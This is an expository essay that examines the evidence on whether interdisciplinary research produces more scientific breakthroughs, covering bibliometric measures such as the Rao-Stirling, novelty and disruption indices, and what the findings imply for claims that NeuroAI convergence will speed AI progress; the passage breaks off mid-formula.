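# Does Interdisciplinary Research Speed Breakthroughs, and What Follows for AI Progress?

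## What the question means and how breakthroughs are counted

Interdisciplinary research draws on more than one field. Funders have promoted it for decades, and one reason they give is that important discoveries often happen where fields meet. It is now common. Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang (2018), in *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output*, cite a US survey of new doctorates in which 40 percent of respondents in 2013 reported two or more fields of dissertation research, up from 24 percent in 2001. A stronger form, called convergence, deliberately joins fields around a shared problem. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a grant programme for it, and in the call for proposals, *Growing Convergence Research*, the NSF promises new paradigms that "catalyze scientific discovery and innovation".

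Some scientists carry this idea over to artificial intelligence (AI). Brains are the one working example of general intelligence, they reason, so AI should advance faster if its researchers work closely with neuroscience, the study of nervous systems, and cognitive science, the study of how minds perceive, remember and reason. Taken apart, the inference has three steps:

1. Research that crosses fields yields more breakthroughs than research that stays inside one.
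2. Neuroscience and cognitive science are fields from which AI can draw.
3. So the convergence of AI with neuroscience and cognitive science will bring advanced AI sooner.

People use "advanced AI" loosely, usually to mean systems that match humans across most kinds of intellectual work. Some of those who want more neuroscience in AI care at least as much about robots that can do physical tasks, such as clearing a dinner table.

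### Who holds each step, and what could test it

Research funders, more than anyone else, believe that crossing fields yields breakthroughs. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's national research funder, launched a £65 million pilot in May 2023 for projects that span at least two of its research councils, and it listed "breakthrough projects" among the aims. UKRI received 979 outlines in the first round and 576 in the second, and made 68 awards. UKRI's *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (2026) presents the pilot as a success, but the evaluators mostly measured the applications. These covered a wider spread of fields than projects in two of three comparison schemes, and their odds of counting as novel were about 1.5 times higher in the first round and 2.3 times higher in the second. When surveyed, 84 percent of applicants agreed that the scheme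 was supporting breakthrough or disruptive ideas, but roughly that level of agreement is to be expected from people who had just applied to it for money. The evaluators did not count discoveries, and could not have, because the projects were too new.

This gap between belief and evidence already existed in 2009, when Rafols and Meyer wrote in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity* that they knew of no systematic evidence that more interdisciplinarity leads to better research, although there were plenty of anecdotes. Researchers have since run citation studies on tens of millions of papers. The first step now rests on those studies and on the few attempts to test whether the link is causal.

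Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience". They name the artificial neuron, the convolutional networks that recognise images, and the attention mechanism inside today's language models. Evidence on this claim comes from the historical record of where AI's main advances came from, and from ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system, here a brain-inspired part, to see how much it contributed.

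*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), a manifesto by a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers, states the conclusion about time outright: "to accelerate progress in AI, we must invest in fundamental research in NeuroAI". NeuroAI is their name for research that uses neuroscience to improve AI, and AI to model the brain. But the two premises aren't enough to establish this conclusion. Interdisciplinary research could help science on average but do little for AI, and a shortage of ideas may not be what limits AI progress. The relevant evidence is therefore on whether ideas are getting harder to find, and on how much of AI's progress comes from better methods rather than more computing power.

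### Two meanings of speed

To "speed up breakthroughs" can mean to have more of them per year, or to have the same one at an earlier date. If a new programme raises a field's output from ten breakthroughs a decade to twelve, the rate rises by a fifth, but advanced AI arrives earlier only if the two extra breakthroughs are steps towards it. Conversely, a single borrowed idea could bring one result forward by five years while the count per decade stays at ten. Advocates of convergence argue from a higher rate of breakthroughs to an earlier date, and they rarely note the switch. Zador and colleagues make a more careful claim than the 2022 manifesto did. They want alternative designs to be ready "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen", which is a claim about preparedness and implies little about the date.

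Most of the data do not address either meaning directly. A typical citation study reports the chance that a paper with some feature becomes a hit, not how many hits are produced per year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five in every 100 ordinary papers become hits, compared with eight in every 100 papers that cross fields, but that papers that cross fields take twice as long to write. A laboratory that writes 100 ordinary papers in ten years gets five hits. If it worked across fields, it would write 50 papers in the same time and get four hits. Its odds per paper would be higher, but it would produce fewer hits per year. This is a real concern because *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) cites earlier work that found lower productivity among scientists who do interdisciplinary research.

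### Three things called interdisciplinary

A paper can cross fields through its references, its topic or its team. The references show which bodies of knowledge the authors used. Researchers usually infer the topic from the title and abstract. A team crosses fields when its members trained or previously published in different ones.

Research can be interdisciplinary in its references, its topic or its team without being so in all three. If three computer scientists take a learning rule from an article on the rat hippocampus and try it on image recognition, their references cross fields but their topic and team do not. If a neuroscientist joins a group that trains language models and the group still cites only machine learning, only the team crosses fields. People who argue that interdisciplinary research would speed AI progress mostly want interdisciplinary teams. Zador and colleagues, for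 instance, call for a new generation of researchers trained in both neuroscience and engineering. The large citation studies mostly measure references, so much of the evidence is not about the team composition that the policy would change.

Two studies of "interdisciplinary research" could reach opposite conclusions about the same manuscripts just by measuring it differently. Xiang and colleagues scored 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals of the Institute of Physics Publishing, including rejected ones, on how widely their topics and their references spread across disciplines. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.56. A manuscript one standard deviation higher on references was 0.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted, while a manuscript one standard deviation higher on topic was 1.2 points less likely. These differences are small, and acceptance by a journal is not evidence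 of a breakthrough.

Italian data make it possible to compare measuring interdisciplinarity by a paper's team with measuring it by the paper's references, because every professor in Italy belongs to exactly one of 370 official fields. Abramo and colleagues measured the diversity of the reference lists in 43,667 papers by Italian academics, on a scale that starts at 1 for a list confined to one field. Papers with a single author averaged 2.95, teams from one field 3.32, and teams from several fields 3.86, so the two methods agree on average. Yet the three most diverse reference lists belonged to papers with one author. The most diverse of all, in a physicist's article on the geometry of tessellations, drew on 31 subject categories.

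A method that looks only at the mix of people in a team cannot detect such a paper. The Italian rule never counts a lone author as interdisciplinary. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (2025) builds a profile of each scientist's past topics and measures how much the profiles in a team differ, so a lone author always scores zero, however many fields that person has worked in. Both methods would miss the combination of fields in a solo paper by someone who studied psychology and then moved into computing.

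### The Rao-Stirling index

The usual score for references is the Rao-Stirling index. It puts three properties into one number: how many fields the references span, how evenly they spread over those fields, and how far apart the fields are. Write p_i for the share of a paper's references that fall in field i, and d_ij for the distance between fields i and j, which runs from 0 to 1. The index is the sum, over all pairs of different fields, of

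d_ij × p_i × p_j

The distance between two fields depends on what they cite. Two fields that cite the same literature in the same proportions have a distance near 0, and two that cite almost none of the same literature have a distance near 1.

A paper whose references split evenly between two fields at distance d scores d/2, because the sum counts the pair in both orders (2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × d). Rafols and Meyer report that nanoscience and general materials science are only 0.0354 apart, so an even split between them scores about 0.018. They report a distance of 0.1916 between general materials science and applied physics, which gives a score of about 0.096. If AI and neuroscience were 0.8 apart on a map of science (an invented figure), a paper split evenly between them would score 0.4, and one with nine AI references for every neuroscience reference would score 0.144. Counting each pair once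 would halve every score and leave the ranking unchanged.

The index measures how widely a paper's citations are spread across fields, not whether the paper integrates them. Authors can cite physics in one paragraph and biology in the next without connecting the two. Rafols and Meyer therefore pair diversity with coherence, the degree to which the cited works already resemble one another. If works from several fields are already similar, they probably belong to an established specialty that spans those fields. If they are not, the paper citing them may be making a new connection.

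Measures of interdisciplinarity often disagree widely. Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, ranked 224 subject categories by each of 16 measures. The table gives the ranks of three categories under five of those measures, with 1 as the most interdisciplinary.

| Score | Nanoscience | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low specialisation (references not concentrated in a few fields) | 3 | 201 | 182 |
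| Shannon entropy (number of fields and evenness) | 170 | 224 | 141 |
| Rao-Stirling, averaged over single papers | 192 | 221 | 80 |
| Rao-Stirling, all references pooled | 203 | 79 | 34 |
| Coherence (citation links between cited works from different fields) | 209 | 224 | 152 |

Nanoscience, which most people would call interdisciplinary, ranks third or 209th out of 224 categories for interdisciplinarity, depending on the measure. Mathematics moves from 221st to 79th when analysts pool all the references in the category instead of averaging over papers, presumably because single mathematics papers cite narrowly while different papers cite different things. The formula for how similar two fields are matters just as much. Two versions of the Rao-Stirling index that differ only in that formula had a correlation of 0.18 across the categories. Wang and Schneider conclude that analysts and policymakers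 should treat all such scores with much caution, which seems right. The claim that interdisciplinary papers do better is also incomplete without the score used to measure interdisciplinarity.

### Atypical combinations

A different approach is to measure how unusual a paper's combination of sources is, regardless of field. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, devised the best-known version and applied it to 17.9 million papers. They recorded the journals of every pair of works in each reference list and counted how often papers from the same year cited each pair of journals together. Then they shuffled the citations at random by computer, keeping the number of citations each paper gave and received, and counted again. The shuffled networks show how often two journals would be cited together by chance, given how often scientists cite each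 one.

The z-score of a pair is the real count minus the average shuffled count, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. Suppose scientists cite two journals together 40 times in a year, while the shuffled networks average 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The z-score is (40 − 100) / 20 = −3. Negative scores mark atypical combinations and positive scores mark conventional ones, and a lower negative score means a more atypical pair. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

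A paper with many references has many pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarized each paper with two numbers. The median z-score describes the paper's typical pair, and the tenth-percentile z-score describes its more unusual pairs. In the 1990s, fewer than 3% of papers had a median below zero, but about 41% had a tenth percentile below zero, so a typical "novel" paper is a conventional paper with a few unusual pairs.

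Atypical combinations of sources are not the same as interdisciplinary ones. In the 1990s, only 40.1 percent of journal pairs that joined different fields had a z-score below zero, meaning they were cited together less often than expected by chance. Many fields have been neighbours for so long that citing them together is routine. A study that finds a benefit from atypical combinations therefore does not show a benefit from crossing fields, and people who cite such studies in favour of convergence tend to leave this out.

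### The disruption index

The Rao-Stirling index and the z-score describe what went into a paper, and analysts can compute both soon after it appears. The disruption index describes how later papers cite it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed the index in 2017, and it has since become the usual way to measure breakthroughs across millions of papers. Leibel and Bornmann (2025) explain in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* that the index rests on the idea that a disruptive work makes its predecessors less necessary, so later scientists cite the work and stop citing what it built on. If they cite the work together with its sources, it consolidated existing knowledge.

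The calculation sorts later papers into three groups. N_F is the number that cite the work and none of its sources. N_B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its sources. N_R is the number that cite at least one of the sources but not the work. The index is

(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

If 30 later papers cite the work but not its sources, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the sources, the index is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10 + 60) = 20 / 100 = 0.2. If the 30 and the 10 were swapped, the index would be −0.2, which marks a consolidating work. The index ranges from −1, when every later paper cites the work together with its sources, to 1, when every later paper cites the work but not its sources.

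"Disruptive" is a narrower term than "breakthrough". Leibel and Bornmann cite a 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues that gave strong evidence for Bose-Einstein condensation, a state of matter physicists had predicted long before. The paper helped to win a Nobel Prize, but it is a standard case of consolidation because it made the older theory more important. The disruption index also has technical faults. Most importantly, Huang and Xie (2026) show in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that a long reference list mechanically lowers a paper's score.

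### Citations, prizes and expert lists

The oldest measure is the plain citation count. Uzzi and colleagues call a paper a "hit" if it is in the top 5 percent by citations eight years after publication. This is easy to compute and covers every field, but it produces almost 900,000 hits in a collection of 17.9 million papers. Few of these are breakthroughs of the kind that matters for the arrival of advanced AI.

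Prizes and expert lists pick out far fewer papers. Huang and Xie gathered six of them to check the disruption index against human judgment: the papers behind Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards (computer science) and Lasker Awards (medicine), the milestone papers selected by the *Physical Review* journals, *Science* magazine's Breakthroughs of the Year, and the Test of Time awards for older computer science papers that proved their worth. After cleaning, 1,469 papers remained against a background of some 47 million, or about one in 32,000. So "breakthrough" can mean one paper in twenty in one study and one in tens of thousands in another. The measures also don't agree well, since the disruption index tends to rank Nobel papers above ordinary ones and *Science*'s Breakthroughs of the Year below them.

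Expert lists are probably closer to what people mean by "breakthrough", but they are small and favour fields that have prizes, and juries often wait years before recognising work. Two of the six lists are from computer science, and together they contributed 314 usable papers, too few to say much about where AI breakthroughs come from.

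## The view that breakthroughs come from combining distant fields

### New ideas as combinations of old ones

People who expect breakthroughs where fields meet usually start from the theory that scientists and inventors produce every new idea by combining existing ones. Programmers, for example, build applications out of libraries that other people wrote, and chemists look for drugs by varying and recombining known structures. The economist Joseph Schumpeter applied this view to whole economies, arguing in 1934 that new combinations of existing ingredients drive development, according to a summary by Teng, an economist at Yale.

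Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, turned the idea into a model of economic growth. He compared research to an agricultural station that breeds better plants by crossing the varieties it already has. Each successful cross becomes a new variety, which breeders can then cross with all the others. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of ideas from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. The number of untried combinations soon far exceeds what anyone could try. Weitzman concluded that growth may be limited less by a shortage of possible ideas than by people's ability to turn an abundance of them into usable ones.

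Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, extends the count from pairs to combinations of any size. He points out that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. He shows that if the value of each combination is a random draw from an exponential distribution, in which very good ideas are rare, the best of K draws is worth roughly the natural logarithm of K. The best of a thousand draws is worth about 6.9 and the best of a million about 13.8, so a thousand times more draws only doubles the best result. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ingredients. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes and twenty allow more than a million, so doubling the ingredients is enough to double the value of the best recipe. This works only if researchers can sift the recipes, and Weitzman worried about whether they could.

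In both models, it makes no difference whether the combined ideas come from the same field or different ones. Advocates of crossing fields add that distinction, arguing that specialists have already tried many of the combinations within their own field, so most of the untried ones lie between fields. The arithmetic supports this argument. If ten fields have 100 ideas each, 450,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs (90 percent) join ideas from different fields, and a researcher who reads only one field will never consider those pairs.

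Weitzman's conclusion is a problem for this argument, though. If progress is limited by the capacity to work through possible ideas, having more of them doesn't speed it up. Combining fields would help only if pairs of ideas from different fields were better, on average, than pairs from the same field, or if people could pick out the good ones more easily. The theory doesn't address either condition, so advocates need data showing that at least one is true.

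### A few unusual sources among familiar ones

The best-known data come from Uzzi and colleagues, who used their two z-scores for each paper to divide papers from the 1990s into four groups. One score showed whether a paper's typical pair of cited journals was more or less conventional than the median paper's, and the other showed whether its more unusual pairs were atypical. They then counted the hits in each group, defined as papers in the top 5 percent by citations. The last column of the table shows each group's share of all hits, calculated by multiplying group size by hit rate.

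| Typical pair | Unusual pairs | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More conventional | Atypical | 6.7% | 9.11 | 12% |
| More conventional | Not atypical | 44% | 5.82 | 51% |
| Less conventional | Atypical | 26% | 5.33 | 28% |
| Less conventional | Not atypical | 23% | 2.05 | 9% |

The top row is the strongest evidence for the recombination view. Papers that built on a very familiar literature and added a few unusual sources became hits at nearly twice the average rate, which was 5 in 100. The pattern held in every decade from 1950 to 2000, and whether Uzzi and colleagues defined hits as the top 1 or the top 10 percent. In 64 percent of the 243 fields they examined separately, this mix had the highest hit rate of the four.

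The table also shows that the finding supports only a small amount of novelty. Papers with unusual pairs and a less conventional core did barely better than average, and hit rates peaked among papers more conventional than about 85 to 95 percent of all others. When Uzzi and colleagues tried stricter definitions of a novel paper, the advantage held if at least about 20 percent of a paper's pairs had to be atypical, but it disappeared once they required more than about 30 percent. Mostly conventional papers produced half of all hits because they are so common. A funder who backed only papers with atypical sources would have missed about 60 percent of the hits.

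Teams were more likely than solo authors to combine mostly conventional pairs of cited journals with a few atypical ones, the mix associated with highly cited papers. Among papers with three or more authors, 49.7 percent had atypical pairs, compared with 36.1 percent of single-author papers, and the teams' typical pairs were just as conventional. Uzzi and colleagues suggest that a team can keep the depth of specialists while one member brings in something unfamiliar. This is plausible, but they counted authors without checking each author's field.

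A pair of journals from different fields can be typical or atypical. For example, *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* have a z-score of 3,386, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Brain Research* have one of −121.

### Pairs that nobody had cited together before

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, set a stricter test. They looked for pairs of journals that no paper had cited together since 1980, and gave more weight to pairs that were harder to join. To judge the difficulty, they compared the two journals' companions: the other journals that scientists had cited alongside each of them in the previous three years. A paper's novelty is the sum, over all the new pairs in its reference list, of

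1 − cos(i, j)

where cos(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the companions of journals i and j. It is 1 if the two journals have the same companions in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. In an example that Wang and colleagues give, scientists had cited one journal three times with a journal J3 and five times with a journal J5. They had cited another journal six times with J3, twice with J4 and three times with J5. The similarity works out at 0.81, so this new pair adds only 0.19 to the score. A pair without any common companions adds 1.

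A 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann on imaging brain tissue, for example, had a novelty score of 5.79, which put it in the top 1 percent of its field. They put a cutting device inside an electron microscope. The microscope scans the surface of a block of tissue, the device shaves off a thin slice, and the cycle repeats. This produces an aligned stack of images in which neuroscientists can trace single nerve fibres. Both instruments already existed. The paper cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, and all nine joined *Nature Materials* to a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology.

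Such papers are rare: of the roughly 660,000 articles from 2001 that Wang and colleagues analysed, 89 percent contained no new pair. They called the top 1 percent in each field "highly novel" and tracked citations to every article for 14 years, comparing articles from the same field with equally long reference lists and equally large teams. In the 2016 working paper, which has the full results for a nearly identical sample, a highly novel paper had 49 percent higher odds of reaching the top 1 percent by citations. Wang and colleagues report 40 percent because they read the regression coefficient of 0.398 directly as a percentage, but the odds ratio is e^0.398, or 1.49. This raises a chance of 1 in 100 to about 1.5 in 100.

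Novel papers were also more likely to fail. Relative to landing in the middle 80 percent, their odds of reaching the top tenth and of falling into the bottom tenth were both 18 percent higher. Advocates consider this a good gamble for a public funder with a large portfolio, because a failed project costs one grant while a major discovery can be worth thousands. Highly novel papers also had 30 percent higher odds of being among the sources of a later big hit than papers with the same number of citations, so some of their value shows up in other people's work.

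Highly novel papers had 87 percent higher odds of being in the top 1 percent by citations from other fields, but no advantage in citations from their own. Wang and colleagues interpret this as resistance within the papers' own fields. Alternatively, a paper that draws on several fields may be visible to more people who might cite it. The advantage took several years to appear, and it was less reliable in the social sciences and humanities.

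Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if another paper used it again within three years. This slightly favours novelty because it leaves out combinations that nobody took up, but they report that the results hold without this condition.

### Outsiders who solve another field's problem

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) asked what kind of people produce surprising work, using 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. For each paper, they recorded its contents (the official keywords attached to it) and its contexts (the journals it cites). They then trained a model on earlier years to predict which combinations scientists would publish next.

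The model gives each keyword or journal i a popularity, r_i, and a set of shares, θ_id, which spread it over hidden topics d and add up to 1. The expected number of papers that combine a given set of items is

(sum over topics d of the product of θ_id) × (product of r_i)

The first bracket is the chance that all the items belong to the same topic. Suppose there are two topics, and two keywords each have 0.9 of their weight on topic A and 0.1 on topic B. The bracket is then 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the second keyword instead had 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, the bracket would be 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the model would predict less than a quarter as many papers. The less probable a published combination was under the model, the more surprising the paper. For biomedical keywords, the model ranks a combination that scientists later published above a random one 98 percent of the time.

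Shi and Evans defined a hit as a paper in the top 10 percent by citations for its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits. Those with the most surprising mix of cited journals were four times as likely, and those most surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, with nearly half becoming hits. These effects are far larger than those Wang and colleagues found, but the results aren't directly comparable, because Shi and Evans compared surprising papers with papers in general rather than with papers of similar length and team size.

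Shi and Evans then tested three ways in which people can bring fields together. A surprising career is one in which a scientist has published in an unlikely mix of journals, and a surprising team is one whose members have collectively done so. In what they call an expedition, a team publishes in a journal distant from those its members usually publish in, measured by the average distance between those journals and the new one. Hits became gradually more common as careers and teams became more surprising, but expeditions were the strongest predictor. Papers from the most distant expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. The advantage remained when neither the team nor its members' careers were unusual, as when a team of physicists publishes a solution to a problem in biology.

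This result supports the claim that distant ideas matter, but it gives less support to the usual policy of funding mixed teams and broad training, which were the weaker predictors in this study. If the result is taken at face value, someone who wanted neuroscience to help AI would invite neuroscientists to work on problems AI researchers already have and to publish the answers where AI researchers will read them. Shi and Evans note that they found a correlation and call for experiments. Their data also include only attempts that led to a published paper.

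The papers behind Nobel Prizes in medicine do not fit this view so well. They had surprising keywords, but their mix of cited journals was less surprising than average. Shi and Evans explain this by saying that disciplines award prizes and undervalue work that crosses their boundaries. That may be right, but citations may also exaggerate the importance of papers that cross fields, particularly papers about tools, because scientists in many fields cite a useful tool whether or not it changed how they think. One of Shi and Evans's examples is a paper on a computer program for searching protein and DNA databases. It is among the 15 most cited papers ever, and it ranks in the 97th percentile for surprising journals and the 15th for surprising keywords.

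A surprising combination can be merely odd. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, adds a score called prescience to separate odd combinations from ones that catch on. Prescience is how much a paper's surprise falls in the two years after publication. It is high when other scientists soon adopt the combination and near zero when they ignore it.

### Do papers that cross fields displace older work?

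Hits are a weak measure of breakthroughs, so the recombination view would be stronger if it also held for other measures. Expert opinion gives it some support. On Faculty Opinions, a website formerly called F1000, scientists recommend notable papers and tag them with labels such as "New finding" or "Technical advance". Papers whose references span more fields are more likely to carry the tags that signal novelty, and they also score higher on two versions of the disruption index.

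*Understanding the relationship between interdisciplinary knowledge and disruption in science* (Yang, 2025) is the largest test of disruption. It covers 38.9 million journal articles published between 1960 and 2020 and measures how their references spread over 292 subfields. An article counted as disruptive if its disruption index was above zero, and about 25 percent qualified. The comparison controlled for the number of references, team size, the authors' records, the prestige of their institutions, grant funding, year, field and journal.

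Yang found a positive but very small link. An article whose references covered more fields by one standard deviation, a large increase, had 2.9 percent higher odds of being disruptive. For articles that would otherwise have a 25 percent chance, this corresponds to a chance of about 25.5 percent, or one additional disruptive article in every 200. With tens of millions of articles, even an effect this small is statistically clear.

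The distance between the fields had even less effect. Yang measured it as the largest gap between any two fields in the reference list, and the result was positive but not statistically significant in a sample of nearly 39 million. This is a problem for the strong form of the view, which holds that distant fields are the ones worth combining. Shi and Evans did find that distance mattered, but they measured how far authors had moved from their usual journals and used citations as the outcome, while Yang measured the spread of sources and used disruption.

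The link Yang found also varies by period and field. Between 1960 and 1975, articles with a higher Rao-Stirling index were less likely to be disruptive. From 1975 to 1990 the link was positive but too weak to distinguish from chance, and from 1990 it was clearly positive and grew. It is positive in the natural sciences and engineering and negative in art, philosophy, history, political science and sociology. Atypical pairs of journals had a steady positive link with disruption across all six decades. The negative result before 1975 counts against a general law about where new ideas come from, although advocates can say that the benefit has grown as specialists have drifted further apart.

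Over the same sixty years, the average Rao-Stirling index in science and engineering rose from 0.144 to 0.226, while the share of disruptive articles fell from 40 percent to 15 percent. Longer reference lists may account for part of that fall, but a gain of half a percentage point per standard deviation is still much smaller than a drop of 25 points. Any benefit from crossing more fields has been too small to show in the overall trend.

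Larger teams drew on more fields and produced fewer disruptive articles. Among teams of the same size, however, articles that drew on more fields were more disruptive, and the difference was greater in large teams. Yang concludes that funders should encourage interdisciplinary work, especially in large teams. The data could also mean that when funders create larger teams to mix fields, the added size reduces disruption more than the mix of fields increases it.

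Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025), in *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, support part of Yang's finding with a different measure. They checked, in tens of millions of papers, how often the works in a paper's reference list cite one another, and found that papers whose sources are less connected in this way are more disruptive. Linking unconnected literatures is close to what advocates have in mind, but those literatures can all belong to one field. A historian, for example, could cite five literatures within history that never refer to one another.

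*Innovation by Displacement* (2025), an analysis of 41 million papers, found the opposite of what Yang found about atypical sources. Papers with more novel sources tended to be less disruptive.

### What inventors take from papers that cross fields

Patents offer a check that does not depend on scientists' citation habits, because an inventor who cites a paper has usually found a practical use for it. *Interdisciplinarity affects the technological impact of scientific research* (Li, Chen and Larivière, 2023) matched the research articles of 2002 with the US patents that cite them. An article was more likely to be cited in a patent if its references spanned more fields and it had a higher Rao-Stirling index. This supports the weaker claim that work which crosses fields is useful.

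In *Interdisciplinary research and technological change*, Li, Chen and Larivière (2026) then sorted the patents using the logic of the disruption index. A patent is destabilizing if later inventors cite it but not the technology it built on, and consolidating if they cite both. Articles with a higher Rao-Stirling index received fewer citations from destabilizing patents and more from consolidating ones. Articles whose references spanned more fields also received fewer citations from destabilizing patents, and articles that joined more distant fields received more from consolidating ones.

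So inventors do draw on research that crosses fields, but mostly to strengthen existing technology. This may be a good way to speed up progress, including in AI, if advanced systems will come from improving present ones. The pattern is less encouraging for Zador and colleagues, who hope neuroscience will supply alternatives to present designs, because a successful alternative would destabilize existing technology.

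## The view that breakthroughs come from depth within one field

### Replacing an idea takes close knowledge of it

Some scholars think scientists make most breakthroughs by replacing an idea that their field relies on, much as an inventor whose patent destabilizes a technology replaces something that other people were using. If they are right, knowing the old idea well matters more than drawing on many fields.

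Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the classic account in 1962 in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to Kuhn, scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", using a shared theory and its methods to solve puzzles without questioning them. They usually set aside results that do not fit, but if serious anomalies accumulate and somebody offers a theory that explains them, the field may abandon the old theory for the new one. Specialists are the most likely to find anomalies, because only someone who knows precisely what to expect can tell that a result does not fit. In the nineteenth century, for example, astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory of gravity allows. Only someone with a thorough command of Newtonian astronomy could have found this discrepancy, which remained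 unexplained until Einstein's theory of gravity.

In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* and a longer follow-up, *Innovation by Displacement*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) turned this account into predictions about citations. They argue that a new idea displaces an old one when it does the same job better, a condition they call functional equivalence. Combinations of distant ideas rarely meet it. Their example is a television built into a microwave oven, which would be new, but nobody would give up either appliance for it. They therefore expect work that combines distant ideas to displace less than work that stays close to one dominant idea. This implies that breadth is a hindrance, which is a stronger claim than that depth is useful.

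The argument is incomplete because an idea from a distant field can do the same job as the one it replaces. For example, solid-state physicists invented the transistor, which replaced the vacuum tube in radios and computers. Finding out how often this happens requires data.

### The double helix

The clearest example Li, Lin and Wu give is the structure of DNA. In February 1953, the chemists Linus Pauling and Robert Corey proposed that DNA has three intertwined chains, with the phosphate groups in the middle. In April, James Watson and Francis Crick responded with a two-chain model. They opened their paper by objecting that the negatively charged phosphates in the middle of the triple helix would repel each other, and that some of its atoms would sit too close together. In their model, the phosphates were on the outside and pairs of bases held the chains together. Both papers answered the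 same question, and biologists needed only one answer. Watson and Crick's paper has 6,311 citations in the data, compared with 118 for Pauling and Corey's.

The Watson and Crick example supports the view in one respect, because they knew exactly what was wrong with the rival triple-helix model. But that model was two months old and had never dominated biology. Li, Lin and Wu treat the most-cited work in a paper's reference list as its "dominant" idea, even if few people cite that work. An advocate of interdisciplinary teams could also use the example, because although the topic was narrow, the people came from different fields. Crick had trained as a physicist and Watson as a zoologist, and they relied on X-ray evidence from Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist.

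Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers is a clearer example of a breakthrough from within one field. It has only seven references, all to mainstream works in logic and mathematics, and the most cited is Kurt Gödel's proof that formal systems rich enough for arithmetic contain statements they can neither prove nor disprove. Turing worked alone on a question logicians had already posed, whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements are provable. He defined a mechanical procedure as one that a simple imaginary machine could carry out, and that machine became a foundation of computer science.

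### Ten breakthroughs that scientists named

Li, Lin and Wu took their cases from a survey of 20 researchers at ten institutions in five countries. Each researcher named three to ten papers that departed significantly from earlier work and three to ten that extended it, which gave 190 papers. The table lists the ten papers that the researchers named most often as departures. Atypicality here is the z-score of a paper's more unusual journal pairs with the sign reversed, so a positive number means atypical sources.

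| Breakthrough | Most-cited source | Disruption index | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick on DNA | Pauling and Corey's triple helix | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Mandelbrot on the length of Britain's coast | Steinhaus on length, shape and area | 0.95 | −4.68 |
| Lorenz on chaos | Rayleigh on convection | 0.81 | 2.27 |
| Turing on computable numbers | Gödel on undecidable statements | 0.71 | −13.75 |
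| Watts and Strogatz on small-world networks | Milgram's small-world experiment | 0.53 | 46.09 |
| Vaswani and colleagues on the transformer, the design behind today's language models | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network | 0.46 | not available |
| A statistical method for finding topics in texts | An earlier method for classifying texts | 0.42 | −24.37 |
| Infants' addition and subtraction | Infants' perception of number | 0.36 | −3.12 |
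| Simulated annealing, an optimization method | The Metropolis algorithm | 0.29 | 17.36 |
| Nash on non-cooperative games | Von Neumann and Morgenstern on game theory | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The ten papers average 0.58 on the disruption index, while papers behind Nobel Prizes average 0.10. Li, Lin and Wu conclude that breakthroughs displace earlier work, but they asked researchers for papers that departed from earlier work and gave them an example of each kind, so they came close to asking for high disruption scores. The survey is better evidence that the index matches what scientists mean by "disruptive" than that breakthroughs have to be disruptive.

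The landmark papers that *Nature*'s editors chose for the journal's 150th anniversary are a fairer check, because nobody asked the editors to pick disruptive work. Nine of the ten are in the data, and all nine score above zero, from 0.08 for a study that grew frogs from transplanted cell nuclei to 0.96 for the paper on the double helix.

"Displacement" is also too strong a word for some of the pairs in the table. People who cite Lorenz on chaos have little reason to cite Rayleigh's 1916 paper, but Rayleigh's account of convection is still used. Similarly, Gödel's theorems still hold after Turing's work.

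The two lists also don't show that researchers who make breakthroughs avoid unusual sources. Of the 17 different papers on the lists that have an atypicality score, eight (47 percent) score above zero. Uzzi and colleagues found atypical pairs in about 41 percent of all papers from the 1990s, so these breakthroughs look much like ordinary papers in this respect. The scores also vary widely. Watts and Strogatz's paper is among the most atypical 1 percent in the data, while the paper on the method for finding topics in texts has very conventional sources.

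### What the index rewards

In a related paper, Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that the index mainly reflects whether a paper has replaced its most-cited source, as light bulbs replaced candles. The reason is that a few famous works collect most citations, so the other sources hardly affect the total. The index is approximately

d / (1 + b)

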